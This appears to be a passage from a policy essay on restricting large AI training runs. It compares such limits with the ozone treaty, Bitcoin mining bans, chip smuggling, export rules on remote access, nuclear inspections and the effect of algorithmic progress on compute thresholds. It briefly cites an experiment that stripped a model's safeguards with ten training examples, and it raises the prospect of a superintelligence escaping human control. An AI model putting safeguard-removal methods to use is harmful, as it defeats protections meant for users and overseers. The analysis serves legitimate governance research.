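The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and by 2010 they reported making almost no CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. CFC-11 remains in the air for about 50 years, so its concentration should have kept falling at a predictable rate. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric measurements showed the decline had slowed by about half. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Changes in air circulation and leaks from old foam could not easily explain so large an increase, so unreported production was the most likely cause.

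The measurements pointed to eastern Asia but not to a particular country. In July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues confirmed the region by combining frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how air had reached them. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because much of the world had no station close enough.

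Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. China had stepped up inspections after the reports, but measurements of related gases suggest that production was already falling in 2017 and 2018, so publicity probably doesn't fully explain the decline. Revealing the breach took more than five years, and locating its main source took another year.

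AI training leaves no trace in the atmosphere. The closest substitute is comparing the number of chips made with the number registered, which also works without the offender's cooperation. An authority could start doing this on the first day, but a five-year delay would make the comparison useless against a training run that lasts a few months.

### Chinese cryptocurrency mining

China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining in 2021 shows how quickly computing can move. Miners run specialised machines that compete to add entries to Bitcoin's ledger, and anyone can estimate their combined speed from the ledger. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share from the internet addresses of miners in several large mining pools.

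| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% | 4% | 1% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% |

Chinese authorities called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, several provinces closed mines in June, and the central government declared a nationwide ban in September. Bitcoin's total computing speed fell by about half between May and early July, then recovered by December as miners installed their machines abroad. Kazakhstan received so many machines that its grid ran short of electricity and the government cut off power to miners.

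The return to 21% probably overstates the change in actual mining, because the Cambridge researchers suspected that many miners had never stopped and had used foreign internet addresses to hide their location. They published the figures in May 2022, a year after the crackdown began. In November 2025, Reuters cited an industry estimate that China again had about 14% of global mining and found that a leading manufacturer's sales there had recovered.

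Mining partly returned even though Chinese officials had wide powers and help from state-owned electricity companies, so governments cannot assume a ban will be enough. Miners could split up their operations more easily than AI developers could, because a few mining machines in a shed earn as much per machine as thousands in a warehouse, while a large training run needs many closely connected chips. Mining was also easier to study because Bitcoin's total computing speed is public. There is no public ledger that would show AI training falling in one country and rising in another.

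### Smuggled AI chips

By June 2023, eight months after the American export controls began, Reuters had found traders selling restricted chips in Shenzhen. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), an account of Epoch AI's work in the partisan outlet Blaze Media, gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reaching China through 2025, enough for at least 29 clusters of 10,000 chips each.

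Prosecutions cover only part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, starting in October 2024. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Department of Justice, 2026). Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants showed auditors non-working replicas after the real machines had left. If so, an inspection that only counted machines would have missed the diversion. By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

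The Megaspeed case shows how slowly an investigation can move after the first warning. In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales and began to investigate Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June American agents visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, as Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. The government publicly confirmed the investigation in November 2026 but announced no charges against the company.

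Supply may have continued after sales to one buyer stopped. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times claim that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says it had the department's permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. A chip authority should suspend a company's subsidiaries and resellers at the same time as the company, and require them to account for the chips they already have.

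Finished models might also provide evidence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims to have found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in the published weights of models from four Chinese laboratories, according to Blaze Media. This is plausible because the starting values of a model's weights can depend on the chip that generated them, but other researchers would need to reproduce the result. Even if they did, it would not prove smuggling, since a laboratory could have rented the chips abroad.

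### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, it appeared to be lawful for data centres outside China to rent computing power to Chinese customers. An export rule from October 2023 covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention computing power delivered over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

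The Commerce Department's new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), imposes a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers will divert chips. A separate control on remote access applies worldwide to chips for any data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. There are 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials will decide applications case by case, and systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

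Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that need a licence, though it is not one of the five on the department's list. The two lists are consistent because the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster explain, and the Emirates belong to one of those groups.

The remote-access control may face a challenge in court. The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed one. According to National Law Review, the department now maintains that the 2023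 rule covered such services all along. If a court disagreed, data centres might be free to resume these services.

The threshold is high for a limit on training. A data centre may provide up to about 758 H100s to the restricted companies without triggering the control, and those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 31 days at half their peak 16-bit speed. A company might also rent smaller amounts from several operators. The rule counts data centres together if they share resources as a unified whole, but it may be hard to prove that two unrelated operators do so just because a customer uses both.

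Developers in a country that restricts training can evade the limits by renting chips abroad. The country's law should therefore cover training by its companies anywhere in the world, as American anti-bribery law covers payments to foreign officials. Enforcing it would still require records from foreign cloud providers. Under the new US rule, the department tries to secure that kind of help by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

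### Training across several permitted clusters

Developers can also spread one training run over many small clusters. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let each cluster work alone for many steps before sharing its changes with the others. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion weights on one trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The run took an estimated 6 × 10²² FLOP (about six times the product of weights and tokens), which is above the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

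Under the draft, 50 clusters of 16 H100s could each stay unmonitored. Together they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days if the separation did not slow them, or in 58 days if it halved their speed. Linking them for a single run would make them one cluster and break the limit, but inspectors might not notice the link. The chips alone would cost about $25 million, so companies and governments are more likely to do this than hobbyists.

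One of several responses Barnett discusses is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s can hold a model of about 80 billion weights. If each cluster has to hold the whole model, a limit of 320 gigabytes would reduce that to 20 billion. Developers could save memory with slower methods, but the limit would still make large models harder to train, and nobody would have to monitor the traffic between clusters.

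Another response is to lower the permitted cluster size, which would require inspectors to look for even smaller sites. Internet companies could search for suspicious transfers, although a competent developer might disguise them as backups. Barnett also mentions intelligence agencies. Sales records seem a better place to start, because someone who needs 50 clusters has to buy or borrow 800 chips, and those purchases may be traceable even if the training is not.

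### Whether a restriction hands the lead to a rival

Even if all these methods worked perfectly in one country, its rivals could still train whatever they liked. Critics conclude that a restriction would only change who builds the most powerful AI. They argue that the dangerous model would still be built, perhaps by a less careful government, and that the country that had restrained itself would be less able to respond. Barnett accepts their central point, that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint requires international verification.

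This objection is weaker against a short or partial restriction. If American developers advanced at half their current speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last a year. Amodei's waiting period would slow American developers less. Suppose a company trains two much more capable models a year and must wait 60 to 90 days before using each to help build the next. Even if all other work stopped during the wait, the company would lose four to six months a year, so a lead of six to twelve months would last one to three years. That may be enough time for some useful safety research, but a halt of several decades would need China's agreement.

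People also disagree about what the lead is worth. If MIRI's researchers are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first gains nothing, and racing makes the disaster come sooner. But letting a reckless rival build it first would be a serious mistake if careful developers could control it. The objection is strongest for someone who trusts their own country's laboratories to solve the control problem and expects the other side's to fail.

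Joint limits would remove the objection only if each side could detect cheating before the other benefited from it. The time available for detection depends on the limit they choose. The times below are for chips running at half their maximum speed with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers would halve these times.

| Training limit | Hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
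| 10²⁴ FLOP | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 234 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |

These times are another reason to start with a freeze at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, since a cheater would need years or a very large site to exceed it. The two governments could lower the limit as their monitoring improved.

Mutual inspection has worked between hostile governments before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each kept up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Those inspections ended as scheduled in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, later dating the first tests to 2008, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The dispute shows how long a violation can continue after inspectors leave.

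Inspections of chips would be more intrusive than inspections of missiles. A missile inspector could measure a container without learning how the missile worked, but an inspector who checks a training run may see valuable code. Military data centres are even harder to inspect, and Barnett warns that states may refuse access to them. As a last resort, owners could switch chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but few armed forces would accept that for computers they depend on. An agreement could exempt a small, declared number of military chips, as long as there were too few for a prohibited training run.

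The Montreal Protocol also gave countries outside it a reason to join. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-members that showed they were obeying the limits could be exempted. The economist Scott Barrett argues that these measures made joining attractive, because a country outside the treaty would lose both supplies and customers. China and India joined only after members had agreed to help poorer countries pay for the change, so money probably mattered too. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

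Trade bans like those in the Montreal Protocol would put strong pressure on countries that must import AI chips, but much less on China, which is building its own supply chain and already has a large stock. Members could also refuse to buy AI services from non-members, but a model can cross a border as a file, and a government that wanted AI mainly for military or scientific purposes would lose few customers. The Montreal bans worked partly because most large producers and consumers of CFCs joined the treaty early. The equivalent for AI would be for the United States and China to agree first, then use trade bans to bring in other countries.

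## Where chips differ from the goods earlier phase-outs controlled

The Montreal trade bans put pressure on countries outside the treaty because those countries used up their CFCs and had to buy more. But a country cut off from AI chips can keep using the ones it has. Chips also differ from CFCs, PCBs and chemical weapons precursors in other ways, some of which make a staged restriction harder and some easier.

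### A chip is not consumed by use

A can of hairspray released its CFCs within weeks or months, and factories use up precursors when they make ink or pesticides, so if governments cut production of such goods, use soon falls too. A quota on new chips leaves existing capacity in use, because chips keep working year after year. At half its rated speed, an H100 performs about 1.6 × 10²² 16-bit operations a year. Of the goods controlled earlier, PCBs are the most like chips. Monsanto, the main American producer, stopped making them in 1977, but they remained in transformers for decades.

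The durability of chips helps inspectors count them. Thiodiglycol, by contrast, is used up in making products such as ballpoint ink, and it is one chemical reaction away from mustard gas. A factory that has consumed 100 tonnes of it can show inspectors only its records and products, whereas the owner of 100 chips can show the chips themselves, and an inspector can count them again next month. However, inspectors cannot tell from an idle chip what it computed earlier, so repeated counts do not show whether the owner obeyed a limit on training.

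### The same chip does permitted and prohibited work

CFCs damaged the ozone layer whether people used them to cool food or clean circuit boards, so the Montreal Protocol could mostly ignore their use. Chips are more like chemical weapons precursors, whose harm depends on how they are used. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals and precursors unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with it. For example, an ink maker should not need ten times as much of the precursor thiodiglycol as its ink contains. An authority could similarly ask why a company that runs one medium-sized model for a few thousand customers needs 50,000 closely linked chips.

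Restrictions on AI training are harder to enforce than controls on chemical precursors because a cluster's owner can switch it from inference to training within minutes, and back again before the next inspection. Turning a precursor into a weapon takes special equipment and leaves residues that inspectors can find.

The same flexibility makes a restriction easier to accept, because a hospital can keep using existing models while large training runs stop. Barnett expects this continued use to make restraint politically easier. He also warns that opposition may grow as the economy, the armed forces and private life come to depend on AI, so governments may find a restriction easier to adopt early.

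### Accumulated damage and a single training run

Ozone damage depends on the total amount of the chemicals in the atmosphere, so a country that exceeded its CFC limit by a tenth did roughly a tenth more damage than the limit allowed. Illegal production of CFC-11 continued for years but probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by no more than a few years.

Partial compliance helps less if one training run can cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that developers carry out ten secret runs, each with an independent 10% chance of producing a model that causes one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If inspectors prevent half of the runs, it falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, a reduction of just over a third. If each run had a 50% chance, preventing half of them would lower the risk only from 99.9% to 97%. A level of enforcement that would be excellent for CFCs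 could therefore be poor for AI.

Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. One hidden batch can kill many people, but it cannot help its owner design a more dangerous successor.

How much this difference matters depends on which harm a restriction is meant to prevent. People who worry mainly about fraud or cyberattacks expect the damage to grow with the number of capable models and users, so they would see stopping half of the prohibited runs as a considerable success. That would not be enough for the MIRI researchers, who fear a single irreversible mistake.

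The single-event risk is easier to deal with in one respect. Even a perfect ban on CFCs could not repair the ozone layer quickly, because the atmosphere still contains CFCs released in the 1970s. But if nobody has yet trained the dangerous model, a limit that stops the training run prevents all of the harm at once. This is another reason to cap the size of each run from the start.

### Models can be copied without more chips

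Every additional tonne of CFCs required more raw materials and factory work. A trained model is a file that can be copied, and Barnett estimates that it can run on a few chips even if its training took 100,000. If one copy needs 16 chips, the 100,000-chip cluster that trained the model can then run 6,250 copies of it.

Smaller models need even less hardware. Gomes describes free programs that run compressed models on consumer hardware. He also cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. Training on that scale would fall below any compute threshold.

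Someone with a recipe for sarin, the nearest chemical equivalent to model weights, still has to obtain the precursors, build the equipment and survive the work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that design information has often not been enough to build a nuclear weapon, whereas published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive part of AI development. An authority therefore has to act before training, and protect the weights if training goes ahead.

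Limits on hardware would still have some use after a model leaked. A single copy can serve many users, but running thousands of copies to do AI research takes a lot of chips. Control over large clusters could therefore limit how widely a thief used a stolen model, though it would not prevent all use.

### CFC makers had something else to sell

Historians of the ozone treaty disagree about how easy CFCs were to replace. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* says the problem was comparatively easy partly because safer chemicals were available. Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) calls the claim that alternatives were ready before the key decisions "almost entirely wrong", and argues that the threat of deep cuts led companies to develop them.

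Both accounts are partly true. Many aerosol makers had changed to other propellants in the 1970s. But the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, HFC-134a, did not enter commercial production until 1990, three years after the treaty. Chemists already knew the compound, but no company had enough reason to build a factory for it. Electronics companies had considered one CFC essential for cleaning circuit boards, but they switched to water, solvents made from orange peel, or methods that left nothing to clean. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) reports that industry opposition weakened once companies saw controls as inevitable.

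The lack of a substitute for large-scale training is therefore not a decisive objection to setting dates now, but it is less clear what the substitute would be. HFC-134a cooled food as well as CFCs did, and it did not destroy ozone. A training method that produced the same general capabilities with less compute would be a good commercial substitute, but it would reproduce the danger. A safe substitute would have to be useful without those capabilities, as specialised models for medicine or engineering may be. Developers already sell such models, but it is doubtful that these models could earn what investors expect from general-purpose AI.

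Chip companies would also lose more. In the mid-1980s, CFCs brought in about 2% of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer. Data-centre products, mainly AI chips, brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Nvidia could still sell chips for inference, but it would have more reason than DuPont had to fight a restriction.

When users reject the substitutes for a controlled good, they can win exemptions that delay its phase-out, as happened with methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil. The parties to the Montreal Protocol ended its ordinary use in developed countries in 2005. American growers, particularly of strawberries in California, argued that the alternatives were inadequate, and the parties allowed the United States about 37% of its 1991 amount for that year. The exemptions then shrank, but growers still had one for 2016. That 11-year delay was tolerable for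 the ozone layer, but a similar exemption for the largest training runs would defeat the restriction.

### Advanced chips come from very few factories

The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals when governments first became concerned. Chipmaking is even more concentrated. Ansari reports that TSMC's only competitors in the most advanced processors in 2023 were Samsung and Intel, and Barnett's 2026 paper finds that a small number of plants still make virtually all high-end AI chips. By contrast, countries have declared about 5,000 chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

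A new chip producer is also harder to hide. Illegal CFC makers could use fairly simple equipment, whereas an advanced chip factory costs around $20 billion and depends on machines that only one company makes. This difference helps a restriction more than any other, but only with new chips. The United States had one main producer of PCBs, which made it easy to stop production in 1977 but didn't help regulators find the PCB transformers already in use.

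The concentration may not last. Ansari reports that some assessments place China "generations behind" in key areas, while others describe its chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. He estimates that chip producers' leverage could weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Secure meters on chips may not be widespread by 2032.

Export controls could shorten that period as well as extend it. Barnett recommends restricting sales of chipmaking machines to keep production concentrated. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls lead the rival country to develop its own industry faster. A government that wants China to join a restriction later should take that risk seriously, because a Chinese supply chain would be outside its control.

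### Large sites draw visible amounts of power

Inspectors can look for the power lines and cooling equipment of a large data centre, whereas a store of PCBs or precursors may look like any other warehouse. This makes a limit on the largest training runs easier to enforce, but it helps little with a low limit. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, a language model that researchers completed in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than a supermarket may use. He cites an estimate that the run took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of MIRI's limit for training.

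Power use also becomes a weaker signal as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that performance per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that needs 100 megawatts today would need less than 10 in five years. According to the paper, a state could probably already hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it had them. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres.

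### States want what they would have to give up

Governments lost little power by giving up CFCs. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A government expecting such a return has good reason to comply even if others cheat. Chemical weapons mattered more to armies, but in 1985, 12 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile.

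American and Chinese leaders, by contrast, expect military and economic advantages from AI. A government that follows a restriction while its rival cheats may become less secure, which makes such a restriction much harder to agree on and to keep.

Governments of smaller countries without cloud facilities for AI see downloadable models as a way to avoid depending on foreign providers. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries offer AI chips. Paying these governments to accept a restriction could be expensive. The Stimson Center reports that the Montreal fund for developing countries had received $5 billion by November 2023, after more than 30 years. At 2025 prices, the same sum would buy about 195,000 H100s, little more than 1% of the chips in Epoch AI's count.

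### The argument from CFCs to compute

The claim that phase-outs worked for CFCs and can therefore work for compute depends on four premises:

1. A staged restriction almost ended the production of CFCs.
2. It succeeded because CFCs had few producers, users could replace them, and governments lost little by giving them up.
3. Compute resembles CFCs in these respects.
4. Limiting compute would prevent the feared harm, as limiting CFCs protected the ozone layer.

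The Montreal Protocol's record supports the premise that its restrictions succeeded. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), 197 states have ratified the treaty and none has withdrawn, although it permits withdrawal.

The explanation of that success is plausible but less certain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a slightly different list: scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternatives, and economic arrangements that made the burden fair. With only one great success to study, nobody can be sure which conditions were necessary. Methyl bromide's slow phase-out at least suggests that accepted substitutes matter.

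Compute resembles CFCs in having few producers, but differs in what governments expect to lose by restricting it. It is also doubtful that companies could find safe substitutes. Nor is there a scientific consensus on the risk. Atmospheric researchers could measure ozone loss over Antarctica, but AI researchers still disagree about whether a future model would escape human control.

The premise about preventing harm holds only if dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows and inspectors catch nearly every prohibited run. Better training methods make the first condition less likely to hold every year.

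Supporters of the analogy can reply that some conditions for success were also missing in the mid-1980s. According to Legal Planet, efforts to cut CFCs had stalled for ten years, and industry called large cuts impossible. A few determined governments then made a phase-out credible, and companies found replacements they had not previously looked for. A credible end to ever larger training runs could likewise move money into specialised models. Advanced chips also have even fewer producers than CFCs had.

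Opponents can answer that the Montreal Protocol had time to correct its mistakes. Its first limits were too weak, some users kept exemptions for years, and illegal production went unnoticed, yet the ozone layer is recovering. If a single training run can do irreparable harm, governments might not get a second chance to fix a restriction on compute. A government that cheated on compute limits would also gain power, whereas cheating on CFCs mainly saved a country money.

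Opponents have the stronger argument when they say that the success of the CFC phase-out doesn't predict success for chips. Legal Planet's history answers the objection that substitutes must exist before governments set dates, but it gives no reason to expect rival states to give up a military advantage. Designers of chip restrictions have to look at arms control for evidence on that.

### Nuclear materials as a closer comparison

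*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sastry and colleagues draw a closer comparison, likening a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Chips and centrifuges both last through repeated use, serve civilian and forbidden purposes, and can produce something that states want for their security.

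Breakout time, a useful measure from nuclear control, is the shortest time in which a state could make enough material for one weapon. For compute, it is the shortest time in which an owner could complete a prohibited training run. For example, 10,000 H100s need 23 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Nuclear supply chains are less concentrated than those for chips. Sastry and colleagues count between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control.

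Nuclear inspections have an encouraging record at declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that no state had acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and that none had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors missed under the ordinary safeguards agreements, and North Korea left the treaty before it acquired a bomb. Since the late 1990s, supplementary agreements have let inspectors visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice. Baker considers these powers nearly untested against secret facilities.

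Chips would make secret sites even harder to find. Inspectors in Iran took samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. A chip leaves no such particles, and customs officers cannot find one with a radiation detector. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of released model weights.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also differed from a halt in its aim, which was mainly to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It let five states keep theirs, and the world total rose from just under 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. Belfield proposes a similar structure for chips, in which members could export large quantities of the most advanced ones only to countries that comply with safeguards. Those countries could accumulate as many as they could buy. Such an agreement might keep chips away from new owners, but it would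 not stop the United States or China from training larger models. The treaty's success is therefore weak evidence that the leading states would accept a halt.

In 1946 the United States proposed a plan that asked it to give up its nuclear advantage and let an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the 43 works reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object to a freeze on chips for the same reason. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, according to figures that Gomes cites, and a freeze would preserve that five-to-one ratio. A common limit on the size of each training run would be easier to defend, since it would bind both countries equally.

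Hatz disagrees with critics who dismiss the nuclear comparison because the technologies differ. Researchers also use the comparison to describe rivalry between states and to learn from failures, and neither use requires chips to resemble uranium. This reasonably supports drawing warnings from the nuclear record, but not using it to forecast what will happen with AI.

### Which instrument each difference favours

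No earlier agreement covers every property of chips, so a designer has to combine instruments from several of them.

| Property | Effect on a staged restriction | Instrument it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Use does not consume a chip | Harder to reduce the stock, easier to count it | A register with repeated inspections, in addition to limits on sales |
| One chip does permitted and prohibited work | Harder to enforce, easier to accept | Monitoring of large clusters, with inference allowed |
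| One training run may cause the harm | Harder, because partial compliance is worth less, but a timely limit works at once | An early cap on the size of each run |
| Models can be copied without more chips | Much harder once training is complete | Approval before training and strict security for weights |
| Large-scale training has no accepted substitute | Harder, because companies have more to lose | Binding dates, narrow exemptions and support for specialised models |
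| Very few factories make advanced chips | Easier for new chips, no help with old ones | Production records and control of transfers from the factory onwards |
| Large sites draw visible power | Easier for the largest runs, but less so each year | A high first threshold, with satellite searches to help enforce it |
| States value AI for military and economic advantage | Harder to agree on and to keep | Equal limits for rivals, mutual inspection and benefits for smaller members |

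## Revising the thresholds and lifting the restriction

A cap on the size of training runs weakens every year even if everyone obeys it, because better methods and data let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Someone therefore needs the power to change the cap and eventually lift it. The two decisions are connected because the methods developers discover during a restriction determine what they can do with their chips when it ends.

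### How fast a threshold weakens

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. It draws a best-fit line through the models that used training compute most efficiently at the time.

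The estimates cover different years and different kinds of improvement, so both could be right. But a reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the high figure an overestimate. Developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models can look more capable than they are. Reasoning models also get some of their results from extra compute at inference, which a comparison of training compute leaves out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

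MIRI's draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no approval below 10²². The time until a run at the lower figure achieves what now takes the higher one is:

> years = log(100) ÷ log(annual factor)

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ | Time until one H100 does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (invented, for a slowdown) | 11.4 years | 6.8 years |
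| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 8 months |

After that time, anyone could train a model as capable as one trained at today's limit without telling an authority. The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and applies to dangerous capabilities as much as to benchmark scores. Real progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the low rate.

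Progress may also slow once large experiments stop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. According to Epoch AI, better data may account for most of the recent gains. Developers now produce some of that data with large models, which would stop improving under a cap.

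Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, trained its larger model with about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400 of what MIRI's draft would allow without approval. Researchers can therefore find an important idea with little compute, even if they need far more to learn how useful it is. Existing models could help them look for such ideas, because the draft does not restrict inference.

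### Lower limits, smaller clusters or less research

An authority could lower the threshold as fast as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Makers of specialised models would lose little if the new methods helped them too. Groups whose methods had not improved, such as weather forecasters, would lose two-thirds of their allowance each year. If methods became 60 times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to 10²² FLOP within 14 months. Lowering the limit also would not address clusters that inspectors cannot see.

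To keep the same control over hidden training, the authority would have to monitor smaller clusters. At the low rate, the permitted cluster size would shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after a year and fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues think even clusters just below 100 H100-equivalents may become quite difficult to find, and they expect consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

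Governments could instead try to slow progress itself. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. They include chip design because efficient chips draw less power, which makes a data centre easier to hide. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Controlled work could continue under monitoring, but countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

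Inspectors could enforce some of this at the training sites. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. Nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP, and the institute acknowledges it is gambling that no illicit improvement would let a run that small produce superintelligence.

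The draft relies on watching people to find research that leaves no trace in a monitored run. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are probably critical. Keeping track of them seems feasible, but millions of others know the basics, and a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI. Barnett adds that researchers could move to uncooperative countries and that states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors.

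Governments have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. Courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. Biologists accepted voluntary limits on genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975, including a ban on certain experiments with dangerous organisms. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to change fields would be cheaper than policing them and probably provoke less resistance.

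The cost I would worry about most falls on alignment research.

 

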